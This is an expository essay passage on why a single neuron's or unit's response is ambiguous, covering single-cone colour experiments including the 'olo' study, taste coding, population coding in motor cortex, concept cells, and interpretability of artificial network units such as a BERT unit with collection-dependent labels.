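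Another infrared beam scans the retina line by line to follow the eye's movements, producing a video in which single cones are visible. A computer compares each strip of the video with a stored picture of the same retina to work out how far the eye has moved. The computer switches on a visible laser only when the scan crosses the chosen cone.

All the cones look alike in the video, so researchers have to identify their types separately. One way is to measure how much light each cone's pigment absorbs, which gives the right type about 95% of the time.

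### Tiny flashes of one wavelength

Hofer, Singer and Williams (2005), in *Different sensations from cones with the same photopigment*, used adaptive optics and had maps of their subjects' cones, but did not track eye movements. They showed five people flashes of 500, 550 or 600 nm light in the dark that lasted less than 4 milliseconds and were barely bright enough to see. The spots were about a third of an arcminute wide (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), less than half the width of a cone in that part of the retina. Subjects could call a flash white or choose from eight colour names, and two of them also needed a category for flashes they could not describe.

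The table shows the answers for 550 nm, as percentages of the flashes each person saw. It leaves out orange, yellow and the intermediate greens.

| L cones : M cones | White | Red | Green | Blue or purple | Indescribable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2.7 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| 1.1 : 1 | 4 | 2 | 13 | 12 | 53 |
| 1.2 : 1 | 7 | 5 | 24 | 19 | 25 |
| 1.9 : 1 | 29 | 28 | 11 | 22 | 0 |
| 16.5 : 1 | 56 | 42 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |

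The physical light was the same every time, but every subject used white and at least five other colour names. The blue and purple answers are especially surprising because S cones are more than a hundred times less sensitive than L and M cones at 550 and 600 nm, and make up only about 5% of the cones in this part of the retina. Almost all of these sensations must therefore have come from L and M cones.

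Hofer and colleagues suggest that people saw blue when a flash happened to excite M cones much more than L cones. This makes sense because, among natural lights, the ratio of L to M responses is lowest at about 460 nm, which is blue. A blue light is therefore the nearest natural equivalent of an M cone responding almost alone.

Flashes that fell between an L cone and an M cone and excited both equally cannot explain all the white answers. If they did, people with similar numbers of L and M cones should have seen white most often, but they saw it least often. The clearest case is the subject with 16.5 L cones for every M cone, who called 56% of the flashes white. Hofer and colleagues simulated flashes landing at random on his retina and found that fewer than a quarter of the visible ones would excite both cone types, even if the retina pooled the signals of all the cones in the patch. Many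 of his white sensations must therefore have come from L cones alone, as most of his red ones presumably did.

This contradicts an old idea that each type of cone produces its own sensation. Helmholtz wrote that exciting one set of nerve fibres gives red, another green and the third violet. However, without eye tracking, Hofer and colleagues could not tell which cone a flash had hit, so they did not know whether different L cones gave different colours or the same L cone gave different colours on different occasions.

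### Cones of known type

In *The elementary representation of spatial and color vision in the human retina*, Sabesan, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) used eye tracking to target individual cones in two men. They flashed 543 nm light on each cone for half a second, against a dim, roughly white background. They estimated that the target cone absorbed 20 to 30 times as much light as any of its neighbours. The men called each flash red, green, blue, yellow or white, or said they had not seen it.

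Across 273 L and M cones, the men described 61.8% of the flashes they saw as white, 22.5% as red and 15.7% as green. Their answers for any one cone were fairly consistent. The most common answer for each cone accounted for 78% of its trials on average, and when Sabesan and colleagues retested 60 cones, in some cases months later, the answers were similar.

| Most common answer | L cones | M cones |
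|---|---|---|
| White | 119 | 77 |
| Red | 48 | 1 |
| Green | 7 | 21 |

Eight cones gave the "wrong" colour, about as many as we should expect from mistakes in identifying the cones' types.

People with normal colour vision see 543 nm light as green when it covers a large area, so most of these answers were wrong about the light. Changing the wavelength of the flash made little difference to the answers, as univariance requires. The colour people saw depended on which cone responded, and two L cones that absorbed the same light could reliably produce different colours.

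### A best guess from too little data

Each point on the retina has only one cone, so even in ordinary vision the brain has to estimate what the two missing types would have absorbed there. Brainard, Williams and Hofer (2008), in *Trichromatic reconstruction from the interleaved cone mosaic*, propose that the brain makes the best guess it can from the cone responses it has and from what is common in natural scenes, where neighbouring points tend to be similar and the L and M signals tend to rise and fall together.

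A small example shows how the guess can depend on a cone's neighbours. Each signal is a departure from the background, measured in standard deviations. Suppose that the L and M signals at one point have a correlation of 0.9, and that signals of the same type at neighbouring points have a correlation of 0.75, the value Brainard and colleagues use. For different types at neighbouring points, we assume a correlation equal to the product, 0.675. An L cone gives a signal of 2, and the brain has to estimate the M signal at the same place.

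- With no other information, the best estimate is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The L and M signals are nearly equal, so the spot should look almost white.
- If a neighbouring L cone gives a signal of 0, the estimate is still 1.8. The silent neighbour shows that the spot is small, but it adds nothing about the M signal.
- If a neighbouring M cone gives a signal of 0, the best estimate falls to 0.72 × 2 + 0.26 × 0 = 1.45. The L signal now exceeds the M signal by 0.55 instead of 0.2, so the spot should look redder.

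The weights 0.72 and 0.26 come from standard linear regression with these correlations. On this account, stimulating an L cone surrounded by other L cones should usually produce a sensation of white, which would explain why the man with very few M cones saw white so often.

Brainard and colleagues' model does this for a whole patch of retina. They simulated the 2005 experiment using each subject's measured cones and optics, added photon noise, and reconstructed the most probable image from the cones' responses. They then assigned a colour name to the reconstructed spot. The model reproduced the broad differences between the five subjects, mainly because their proportions of cone types differed.

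This is encouraging but not a strong test. Brainard and colleagues fitted the boundaries between colour names to the same answers they used to test the model, although they used one set of boundaries for all subjects. They also left out the answers where subjects could not describe the flash, which were about half of one subject's answers.

### Does each cone have a fixed colour label?

Sabesan and colleagues favoured another explanation, in which most cones near the centre of gaze feed a detailed black-and-white pathway and a smaller number feed a coarser colour pathway. A cone's connections would then give it something like a fixed label, such as "white" or "red". In support, they found that the cones that produced colour sensations formed patches of two to five, surrounded by larger groups that produced white.

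They also had evidence against an effect of neighbours. Ten of the cones had six immediate neighbours of the opposite type. Stimulating these cones should have produced especially strong colours if the best-guess account is right, or if midget cells' comparisons of L with M determine what people see. All ten produced mostly white. Ten is a small sample, but the result is hard to reconcile with my small example or any simple version of the best-guess account.

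*How We See Black and White* (2022) extends the idea of separate pathways. It proposes that most midget cells serve only black-and-white vision and that a small subset, which also receives signals from S cones, is responsible for hue.

Schmidt, Boehm and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision*, tested whether cones carry fixed colour labels by stimulating two cones at once. If a "red" cone and a "white" cone feed separate pathways, flashing both should look as red as flashing the "red" cone alone. If every cone contributes to both pathways in different proportions, flashing both should look about halfway between red and white.

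Three people, who also wrote the paper, judged flashes on single cones and on 198 pairs of cones. They described each flash by dividing 100% among red, green, blue, yellow and white, in steps of 20%. Each cone in a pair received about half as much light as a cone flashed alone, so that the two kinds of flash were equally easy to detect.

The average of the two separate sensations predicted the colour of the pair well, accounting for 73% of the variation between pairs on the red–green scale and 75% on the yellow–blue scale. This is good evidence against strictly separate populations.

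Cone type also had a smaller effect. Light on two cones of the same type looked more strongly coloured than the average predicted. Light on an L cone and an M cone together tended to look white, and slightly whiter than the average predicted, though this last difference could be due to chance. In one session, light on an M cone alone looked greenish and light on an L cone alone looked orange, but light on both had no clear colour. The colour seen when an L cone is stimulated therefore also depends on the M cone's response.

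A weaker form of the label idea is still possible. Each cone could have stable connections of different strengths to colour and black-and-white circuits, which would explain why the colour it produces stays the same for months. This is compatible with the best-guess account, because the brain could have learned those strengths from experience. Testing whether a cone's sensation changes with the types of its silent neighbours would separate the two accounts, but the evidence is mixed. Schmidt and colleagues found no relationship between the colour a cone produces and the number of L cones among its six nearest neighbours, but *Sensations from a single M-cone depend on the activity of surrounding S-cones* (2018) reports an influence from nearby S cones.

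A newer study, *Local variations in L/M ratio influence the detection and color naming* (2025), found that people were more likely to see a brief flash as coloured where it fell on similar numbers of L and M cones. Its spots were 2.25 arcminutes wide, so each covered several cones, and an earlier version of the study lists 32 test sites in one person and 26 in another. The result fits the view that colour depends on a comparison between L and M cones, but it seems hard to reconcile with the finding that L–M pairs look white. Two cones may be too few for the comparison to work, but it is too early to say from two subjects.

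### How many cones does it take to see green?

If a green light can look red or white when it stimulates one cone, it should look green when it stimulates enough cones. Vanston, Boehm and colleagues (2023), in *It's not easy seeing green*, looked for this transition in four people. They showed 543 nm spots that covered about 1, 7 or 19 cones and asked whether each spot looked greenish, reddish or pure white.

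Spots looked green more often when they were larger or brighter. A spot about six times as bright as the dimmest visible one looked green on most trials if it covered at least six cones. The one-cone spots were always dim, so the experiment did not fully separate the effects of size and brightness. However, earlier work had found that brightening a single-cone flash does not change its colour.

Vanston and colleagues also tested whether the eye's natural movements affect the colour people see. Some spots moved with the eye and so stayed on the same cones, while others swept across the retina as the eye moved. The sweeping spots reached many more cones in half a second but did not look green more often. The visual system therefore seems to need responses from several cones at about the same time, at least for flashes this short. With only four subjects, the study might have missed a small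 effect of movement.

### Driving only the M cones

Stimulating a single cone removes the ratios between cone responses, but experimenters can choose those ratios by stimulating thousands of cones individually, including ratios that no ordinary light can produce.

Because the sensitivity curves overlap, no ordinary light excites M cones alone. With standard sensitivities, the M cones' share of the total catch is about 52% at 500 nm and 53% at 535 nm. It peaks only slightly higher between those wavelengths, and no mixture of wavelengths exceeds that peak. An M share of 100%, at the M corner of the triangle, is far outside the range of natural lights.

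Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to reach that corner. They mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each of five people, about 4 degrees from the centre of gaze. Their system tracked the eye's movements and delivered about 100,000 tiny doses of laser light per second to chosen cones. The subject looked at a fixed target and saw a small coloured square off to one side. Fong and colleagues call the method Oz and the colour of pure M-cone stimulation "olo".

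The researchers did not stimulate M cones alone. They could not measure the stray light directly, but in the model that best fitted their results, the target cones accounted for only about a third of the light absorbed by cones, and neighbouring cones absorbed the rest.

Although only a third of the light reached its target cone directly, this was enough to produce an unnatural ratio. In the model, the stray light falls evenly on all the cones. If 32% of the cones are M cones and one dose is aimed at each of them, each M cone gets a third of a dose directly and 0.32 × ⅔ = 0.21 of a dose as stray light, or 0.55 in total. Each L cone gets only the 0.21, so the M cones receive about 2.6 times as much light as the L cones. Fong and colleagues used lasers of 488 and 543 nm. L and M cones are about equally sensitive to 543 nm light, so with that laser the targeting lowers L/M from about 1 to about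 0.4, whereas the lowest L/M of any natural light is about 0.58.

The five subjects made 222 colour matches, including matches to other Oz colours. The Oz square and an adjustable square alternated in the same place, each shown for one second and followed by a second of darkness. To test olo, Fong and colleagues used an adjustable light with a very narrow band of wavelengths, which is as vivid as natural light can be. Every subject had to add white to olo before this light could match it, and the matching wavelengths were 501 to 512 nm.

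As in some ordinary colour matches, the added light goes on the test side:

olo + white = light of a single wavelength

Olo must lie outside the natural range, because olo mixed with white matched a single-wavelength light. If olo had the same cone shares as some natural light, adding white would give a natural mixture whose point in the triangle lies inside the curve of single-wavelength lights, so it could not match a light on the curve. This argument doesn't require knowing each person's sensitivity curves exactly.

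Fong and colleagues also ran a control in which they aimed each dose two cones away from its target. The retina received the same laser light in the same small doses, but the square went back to roughly the laser's ordinary colour. These trials were mixed at random with the others, which matters because three of the five subjects were co-authors. Those three did not know which kind of trial they were seeing. The other two belonged to one of the laboratories but did not know the purpose of the study.

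The 543 nm laser ordinarily looks green, but when aimed accurately it produced colours from orange through yellow and green to blue-green. The wavelength never changed, so the differences in colour must have come from the pattern of responses across the cones. In another test, subjects judged the orientation of a red line on an olo background, both made with the same laser. They were accurate when the doses hit the right cones and could only guess when the doses missed. Expectations could influence how a subject describes a colour, but they would not help with this task.

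The matches are less exact than those for ordinary lights. Parts of the square sometimes took on the laser's own colour, and subjects were told to match the part that looked least like that colour. The matches therefore measure the system's best performance rather than the average colour in the square.

### Is olo a new colour?

Subjects described olo as "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue". On a scale from 1 to 4, they always rated its saturation 4, while they rated the single-wavelength lights that matched its hue 2.9 on average.

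When the paper came out, the vision scientist John Barbur told *The Guardian* that olo was a more saturated green and not a new colour. The disagreement is partly about what "new" means. Olo is new in the sense that no natural light matches it unless white is added to olo. But if a new colour must have a hue that people have never seen, the subjects' descriptions suggest that olo isn't one, because every hue they reported had a familiar name. Adding white to a light can shift its hue, so undiluted olo may not have exactly the hue of light at 501 to 512 nm.

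People had probably seen colours outside the natural range before Fong and colleagues' experiment. If someone stares at a strong red light until the L cones become less sensitive, a green light looks unusually vivid, but the effect fades quickly and is hard to measure. The experiment's advance was to keep such a colour visible long enough for people to match it.

Natural light never produces an L/M ratio of 0.4, so the subjects could not have learned from it what that ratio looks like. Yet they saw a familiar hue, a stronger version of the blue-greens in which M cones have close to their largest natural share. A plausible explanation is that the visual system extrapolates from the ratios it has learned. Researchers who push an artificial network's activations outside their usual range also have to work out whether the result reflects how the network normally operates.

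Fong and colleagues suggest using the method to make some cones respond as if they contained a different pigment. Colour-blind people could then receive the signals of a third type of cone and, unlike the treated squirrel monkeys, say whether they see new hues.

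## How far does the argument apply to other neurons?

The argument about cones applies to any neuron whose response can stay the same while the property we want to infer changes. Many neurons in the visual cortex, for example, respond to edges, each most strongly at one orientation. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, point out that such a neuron can respond equally to two edges tilted by the same angle on either side of its preferred orientation. Neurons with other preferred orientations can resolve the ambiguity.

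How much else carries over from colour is less clear, and researchers have argued about it for decades in the case of taste.

### Does taste work like colour?

In 1941 Carl Pfaffmann published recordings from single taste nerve fibres. According to *Taste, Olfaction, and the Central Nervous System*, the fibres rarely responded to only one substance. The psychologist Robert Erickson used colour vision to explain how the brain could still tell tastes apart. He proposed in 1963 that taste depends on the pattern of activity across many broadly tuned fibres, and he extended the idea to other senses in 1968. In *A study of the science of taste* (2008), he traces the idea to Young's remark that no point of the retina has room for a separate particle for every colour.

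Erickson argues that how broadly a neuron responds depends on how many neurons are available. The skin has very many neurons for touch, so each can respond to a small area. But the eye has to register colour at every point of the retina, and the tongue has to register taste at every point of its surface, with only a few neurons for each point. Each of those neurons must therefore respond to a wide range of colours or tastes.

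Erickson also separates quality from intensity, much as the cone shares do. Suppose three fibres respond to a salty solution with 40, 20 and 10 impulses per second, and to a sour one with 15, 40 and 15. The differences between the two patterns add up to 25 + 20 + 5 = 50. If a stronger salty solution doubles every response to 80, 40 and 20, the two salty patterns differ by 70, which is more than the difference between the weaker salty pattern and the sour one. Erickson therefore scales the patterns to the same total before comparing qualities. The two salty patterns are then identical, and the salty and sour patterns still differ by 50.

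The rival theory is that taste has "labelled lines", a local code for taste quality. *The neural processing of taste* defines a labelled line as a neuron whose activity signals the presence of one taste quality, such as sweetness, and nothing else. Evidence from the tongue supports this theory. *Taste Perception* reports that Charles Zuker and Nicholas Ryba found the receptors for sweet, bitter and umami (savoury) in separate populations of taste cells.

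Specialised taste cells don't guarantee specialised nerve fibres, since one fibre could collect signals from several kinds of cell. *Recent advances in taste transduction and signaling* discusses two 2015 studies that recorded from the neurons these fibres belong to and reached somewhat different conclusions from similar data.

Experimenters may disagree partly because they use tastes of different strengths. In *Breadth of tuning in taste afferent neurons varies with stimulus strength*, 72% of neurons seemed to respond to a single quality when the solutions were weak, but only 49% did when they were stronger. This could happen without a change in any neuron's tuning. Suppose a neuron gives 10 impulses for each unit of salt and 3 for each unit of acid, and the experimenter cannot detect a response below 5. At one unit, the experimenter detects only the response to salt, so the neuron looks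 like a salt specialist. At three units, the responses are 30 and 9, so it looks like a generalist.

In other recordings, fibres stayed more specialised as concentration changed. *Neuroscience of taste* presents unpublished results from 20 fibres of four types, tested with seven substances at four concentrations. On average, each type responded only to substances of one quality at every concentration. This is direct evidence against the claim that any fibre will respond to anything if the solution is strong enough. But the results are averages over five fibres of each type, and the test included only one salty substance and two each of sour, bitter and sweet, so it could have missed responses to other substances.

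The sweet substances in the test were sucrose and SC45647, an artificial sweetener that works at much lower concentrations. If a perfect sweetness fibre responds to both, its response alone still cannot show which one is present or how concentrated it is. The fibre would belong to both a local code for sweetness and a distributed code for the identity of the sweetener.

We can test the comparison with colour by using mixtures. A mixture of two lights looks like one new colour, whereas people can hear the separate notes in a chord. Erickson asked people whether mixtures of tastes seemed like one taste or more than one. Hydrochloric acid mixed with salt or with a quinine compound seemed as much like a single taste as the ingredients did alone. However, only about 39% to 64% of people judged a mixture of sugar with another basic taste to be single, compared with about 85% for sugar alone. Quinine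 also stayed partly separate in some mixtures. Erickson concedes that sugar and quinine may lie outside the continuum of other tastes, so colour seems a better model for some tastes than for others.

Colour vision doesn't fit entirely into either the labelled-line or the pattern model. *Should labeled lines and pattern models be either-or?* (2008) notes that the brightness signal and the two comparisons between cones each have a distinct pathway to the cortex. The cones' responses form a pattern, but each pathway carries a particular signal, which makes it somewhat like a labelled line.

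### Coarse coding

In Hinton's *coarse coding*, each unit covers a large region, and the regions overlap enough for the combination of active units to give a precise answer. Suppose we want to record which square of a 12 × 12 grid contains a mark. One unit per square takes 144 units. Instead, we can cover the grid with 16 tiles of 3 × 3 squares and use one unit per tile. We then add two more layers of the same tiles, each shifted diagonally by one square from the layer before. One unit is active in each layer, and together the three active units identify the exact square. Ignoring the extra tiles at the edges, this takes 3 × 16 = 48 units instead of 144.

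With tiles *n* squares wide, we need *n* layers, each with 1/*n*² as many units as there are squares. The total is therefore 1/*n* of the number needed with one unit per square. The population is just as precise, even though each unit is less precise.

The saving holds only when there is one mark. Two marks with an empty square between them activate the same tiles as three marks in a row, because in each layer the middle square shares a tile with at least one of its neighbours. Similarly, a yellow light and a mixture of green and red can give the same L/M.

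Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, quotes a 1995 version of Thorpe's criterion, in which activity in the units of a local code "can be interpreted directly", without the other units. In the grid, we can tell from one active unit that the mark is somewhere in a block of nine squares. By Thorpe's criterion, the code is local for the block and distributed for the exact square. So whether we can interpret a unit on its own depends partly on how precise an answer we want.

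### Reading the direction of an arm movement

The motor cortex is a region at the surface of the brain that helps control movement. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, worked out the direction of a monkey's reach from 475 cells in this region. Two monkeys reached from a central point to targets in eight directions in three-dimensional space. Each cell fired fastest for movements in one preferred direction and more slowly as the movement turned away from it, roughly following

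rate = *b* + *k* · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction. The constants *b* (the cell's baseline) and *k* (the strength of its tuning) differ from cell to cell.

If a cell has *b* = 20 and *k* = 10, a rate of 25 means that cos θ = 0.5, so the movement was 60° from the preferred direction. Infinitely many directions fit this, forming a cone around the preferred direction. The rate may also have changed for another reason, because activity in the motor cortex varies with the hand's position, speed and force.

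Georgopoulos and colleagues describe each cell's response as a vote. For each cell, they draw an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the difference between the cell's firing rate and its baseline. If the rate is below the baseline, the arrow points the opposite way. They call the sum of all the arrows the population vector, and its direction is their estimate of the movement's direction.

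Four cells are enough to show the calculation for movements on a flat table. Suppose they all have *b* = 20 and *k* = 10, and the hand moves 30° away from straight right, towards the far side of the table:

| Preferred direction | Rate | Rate minus baseline | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 to the right |
| Away from the body | 25 | 5 | 5 away |
| Left | 11.3 | −8.7 | 8.7 to the right |
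| Towards the body | 15 | −5 | 5 away |

The sum is 17.3 to the right and 10 away from the body, so it points 30° from straight right, which is the direction of the movement. If a faster movement doubled every difference from baseline, the sum would be twice as long but point the same way. Speed would then not affect its direction, just as intensity does not affect the ratio between two cones' catches.

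Across the eight directions, the population vector missed the true direction by an average of 14.6°. That figure uses the rates predicted by each cell's fitted curve, but four of the six formulas that used the recorded rates had similar errors, of 13° to 17°. Adding cells made the estimate steadier, but it improved little beyond about 150 cells. In one example the vector pointed in the right direction 160 milliseconds before the arm moved, so it could not have depended on sensations from the moving arm.

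With raw firing rates as votes, the average error rose to 34°. This can happen because a cell with a high baseline pulls the sum towards its own preferred direction, whatever the movement is. In the small example, if the cell that prefers rightward movements had a baseline of 40 instead of 20, the raw rates would add up to an arrow only 15° from straight right.

Georgopoulos and colleagues also showed that the vote is exactly right if each cell's tuning is symmetrical around its preferred direction, the preferred directions are spread evenly, and *b* and *k* are unrelated to the preferred direction. If the four-cell example had three cells that preferred right instead of one, the sum would point 16° from straight right instead of 30°. We could still recover 30° from the rates by weighting the cells differently, so the errors of a simple vote do not limit how accurately we can read direction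 from the population.

The 475 cells had all already shown directional tuning, and all the movements covered the same distance from the same starting point, so the recordings leave open whether the result holds for other cells or movements. The experimenter also had to calculate the direction by combining the cells' responses. The results show that this calculation can recover the direction, but not that anything in the brain performs it.

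### Neurons that respond to one person

In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed nearly the opposite, that perception depends on a small number of active cells, each standing for something specific. In his view, a high firing rate means that the cell's feature is very probably present. A cone doesn't fit this description, but cells further from the senses might.

The best-known evidence comes from people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported cells in the temporal lobe that each responded to pictures of one person. Roy collects several cases, including a cell that responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to pictures of other actresses. Another cell responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein, to his written name and to a computer's voice saying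 it, and to nothing else in the test.

A cone's response depends on both the wavelength and the intensity of light, so it can't separate the two. These cells, by contrast, respond to both a photograph and a spoken name, which have almost nothing physical in common. Earlier stages of processing have evidently removed much of the variation that would make a simpler cell's response ambiguous.

A cell that responds to only one person in the recordings may also respond to others who were not tested, because a patient can look at only about a hundred different pictures in a session. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and a cell responds to 50 of them. If the patient sees 100 randomly chosen pictures, the chance that exactly one activates the cell is about 30%, and the chance that at least one does is about 39%. So about three-quarters of such cells that respond to anything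 in the test would seem to respond to only one thing. This is only a rough guide, because real tests do not use random pictures. Some cells did respond to two things, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Leaning Tower of Pisa, or a spider and a snake.

Roy puts more weight on a 2010 experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues. They found four cells in each patient that each responded to a different picture, then showed two of the pictures on top of each other. The patient tried to make one picture clearer by thinking about it, while a computer adjusted both according to the cells' firing rates. Patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials, or 69%. Roy argues that each cell's activity could be interpreted alone, since it showed what the patient was thinking about. But the experimenters already knew that the answer was one of a few pictures, and we could also identify a light from one cone's response if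 we knew it was one of two lights at a fixed intensity. The computer also compared the cells, making a picture clearer when its cell fired faster than the other picture's cell.

In 2009, Jeffrey Bowers argued that the brain uses local codes, with "grandmother cells" for objects and concepts. Roy explains that, under this view, many cells could represent the same object. He also holds that a local unit can respond to more than one thing. In a well-known computer model of reading, the unit for a letter becomes active for every word that contains the letter, but it still represents only that letter.

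This is a fair reply to the objection that a cell responds to several things, but it makes the theory harder to test. A cell that responds to the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa might be part of a distributed code for both, or it might be a local unit for famous towers. If we choose the label after seeing the results, almost any cell can count as local. We would need to choose the label first and then test the cell with new pictures, including famous towers, ordinary towers and famous buildings that are not towers.

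Roy goes further than Bowers and counts cells throughout the visual system as local, including those that respond to oriented edges, because researchers can describe what each one responds to. But we also know what each type of cone responds to, and we still can't interpret one cone's response on its own.

### When does the argument transfer?

A single unit's response becomes ambiguous when more than one property of the input varies. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure this with a response's *sensitivity* to a property, the proportion of our uncertainty about the property that the response removes. Suppose an M cone receives light A or light B, each half the time. If the intensity is always 100, the catch is 80 for A and 40 for B, so the cone's sensitivity to the difference is 1. If the intensity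 is 200 a quarter of the time and 100 otherwise, the catch is sometimes 80 for B too, and the sensitivity falls to 0.59. If we also use an L cone's response, the sensitivity of the two responses together is 1.

An experimenter who never varied the intensity of the light would conclude that the M cone was a perfect detector of colour. Pohl and colleagues give a similar example. If ripe apples in an experiment are always red and unripe ones always green, a cell that responds to redness will seem to represent ripeness. To distinguish the two, the experiment has to include green apples that are ripe.

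Other neurons can resolve the ambiguity only if their tuning overlaps and their curves have different shapes, as with the cones. Even then, two neurons may not be enough. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that two neurons can give the same pair of responses to two different stimuli, and that adding a third neuron can distinguish the stimuli, as the S cones do for violet and green lights with the same L/M ratio.

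Ratios work in fewer cases than population reading in general. They work for cones because a change in light intensity multiplies every cone's catch by the same factor. In taste, the proportion of neurons that respond to several qualities rises with concentration, so the neurons' relative responses may change along with their overall strength. A brain that used only the ratios between these neurons could mistake a stronger solution for a different taste. It would still need to compare several neurons, but in a more complicated way.

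The argument for reading units together is weaker when each unit is narrowly tuned and rarely active. If a cell responds to 50 of 10,000 people and things, its activity narrows the possibilities to those 50. If a second cell that responds to an unrelated set of 50 is also active, an average of only about 0.25 candidates besides the correct one will be in both sets. The list of active cells then gives nearly all the information about identity, and the ratio of their firing rates adds little. If each person or thing activated just one cell, there would be no ratio to measure. The strength of that cell's response could still be ambiguous, since a weak response might come from a blurred picture of the right person or a clear picture of someone similar.

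The remaining question is how many cells in the brain are like this. The evidence that neurons fall into separate categories, as labels such as "salt neuron" and "face neuron" suggest, can be misleading. Erickson points out that if we test a neuron with any four substances, it will respond best to one of them, so we can always sort neurons into four groups. He adds that the usual statistical methods find apparent clusters even in random data. Fox (2008), in *The labeled line / basic taste versus across-fiber pattern debate*, suggests that types of taste neuron are as poorly defined as the basic tastes that Erickson criticises.

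The firing of many cells in the motor cortex varies with both the direction and the speed of a movement. A study that varied only one of these properties would class such cells as direction cells or speed cells, depending on which property it varied. To show that neurons form real categories, an experiment has to vary several properties independently and find gaps between groups of cells that would not appear if the cells did not fall into groups.

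## What can one unit's activation tell us about an artificial network?

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit produces a single number, its activation. The first layer takes in raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and every later layer takes in activations from earlier layers. We can record activations exactly, without the noise that affects recordings from cones, but a single activation is still ambiguous because of how the unit computes it.

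### A unit adds up its inputs

In the simplest common design, a unit multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and applies a fixed function *f* to the total:

*z* = Σ *w* · *x*

*a* = *f*(*z*)

These equations have the same form as the ones for a cone. The total *z* corresponds to the quantum catch, and the weights to the cone's sensitivities. Any two inputs with the same *z* produce the same activation *a*, so a later unit that receives only *a* can't distinguish them. Physiologists had to establish univariance in cones by experiment, whereas in artificial units it follows from the definition.

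Suppose a unit's inputs depend on two features, A and B. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents.) The unit gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.4, the same numbers as the M cone's sensitivities to the blue-green and orange lights. A second unit has the weights the other way round, and *f* leaves positive totals unchanged:

| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
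| A = 100, B = 0 | 80 | 40 |
| A = 0, B = 200 | 80 | 160 |
| A = 50, B = 100 | 80 | 100 |

The first unit can't distinguish these three inputs. With both units, we can double the first activation and subtract the second, which cancels B and leaves 1.2A. Therefore

A = (2 × first − second) / 1.2

and B = (2 × second − first) / 1.2. For the last row, A = (160 − 100)/1.2 = 50.

Feature A alone always produces activations in the ratio 2 to 1, and B alone produces them in the ratio 1 to 2. Researchers call a fixed set of ratios like this a *direction*, because activations with those ratios lie on a straight line from the origin on a graph with one axis per unit.

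An artificial unit's activation can be more ambiguous than a cone's response because weights can be negative, while a cone's sensitivity can't. A unit with weights of 0.8 for A and −0.4 for B gives 80 when A is 100 and B is absent, and also when both are 200. Many networks also use a function *f* that replaces negative totals with zero, so an activation of zero doesn't show how negative the total was.

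Many recent language models, including the Llama 3.1 model analysed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), use gated units. These units multiply two quantities that each depend on a different weighted sum. A single weighted sum no longer describes such a unit, but its output is still one number, and different pairs of quantities can produce the same output, just as 8 × 10 and 4 × 20 both give 80.

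### Cats, cars and cones

A *polysemantic* unit responds to several unrelated features. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and cars. A cone's response is ambiguous in a different way, because it depends on both the wavelength and the intensity of the same light.

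This difference affects how we can use other units to resolve the ambiguity. Every light has both a wavelength and an intensity, but most images contain neither a cat nor a car. If each appears independently in 1% of images, only about one in 200 of the images with at least one of them has both. A strong activation therefore nearly always means a cat or a car but not both, and we can usually tell which by checking whether a second unit that responds to cats and dogs is active. With cones, we have to measure how strongly each one responds, because L and M cones both respond to almost every visible light.

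It can be hard to tell whether a unit is polysemantic. One that responds to cats and cars might be responding to pairs of shiny round shapes, such as eyes and headlights. To find out, a researcher would have to test it with headlights alone and with cats whose eyes are shut.

### How do researchers label units?

The usual way to label a unit is to run a large collection of inputs through the network and look for what the inputs that activate the unit most strongly have in common. For an image network, a program can also create an image by adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. For a language model, another language model can write the label. Arora and colleagues used labels from an earlier project, in which a language model wrote 20 descriptions of each unit. The project kept the description that best helped a second model predict the unit's activations.

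Synthesised images seem to be less useful than real ones. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) cites a 2021 experiment in which real photographs gave people a better idea of what activated a unit than synthesised images did. In another experiment from that year, synthesised images helped people predict how covering part of a picture would change the activation, but had no significant advantage over other kinds of illustration.

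The strongest examples can also mislead even when researchers describe them correctly. Suppose that every input to the unit that weights A by 0.8 and B by 0.4 contains either A or B, with equal probability, and that all strengths from 0 to 200 are equally common. Inputs with A then produce activations from 0 to 160, and inputs with B produce activations from 0 to 80. All the strongest examples contain A, so a researcher would probably label the unit "A". But B's activations are spread over half the range of A's, so for any activation below 80, B is twice as likely as A to be the cause. If the collection had no inputs with A, a researcher using the same method would label the unit "B".

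### One unit with three labels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this kind of dependence on the collection in BERT, a 2018 language model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and recorded the 768 numbers its final layer produced for each sentence.

Among questions from the website Quora, those with the highest values for unit 221 asked about the meanings of songs. In a collection of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections could have confidently given the unit a label that didn't fit the other two.

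To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether its sentences were strong examples or random ones.

| Ten sentences from one collection | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest values for one unit | 20 of 25 |
| Highest values along a random direction | 27 of 33 |
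| Chosen at random | 4 of 29 |

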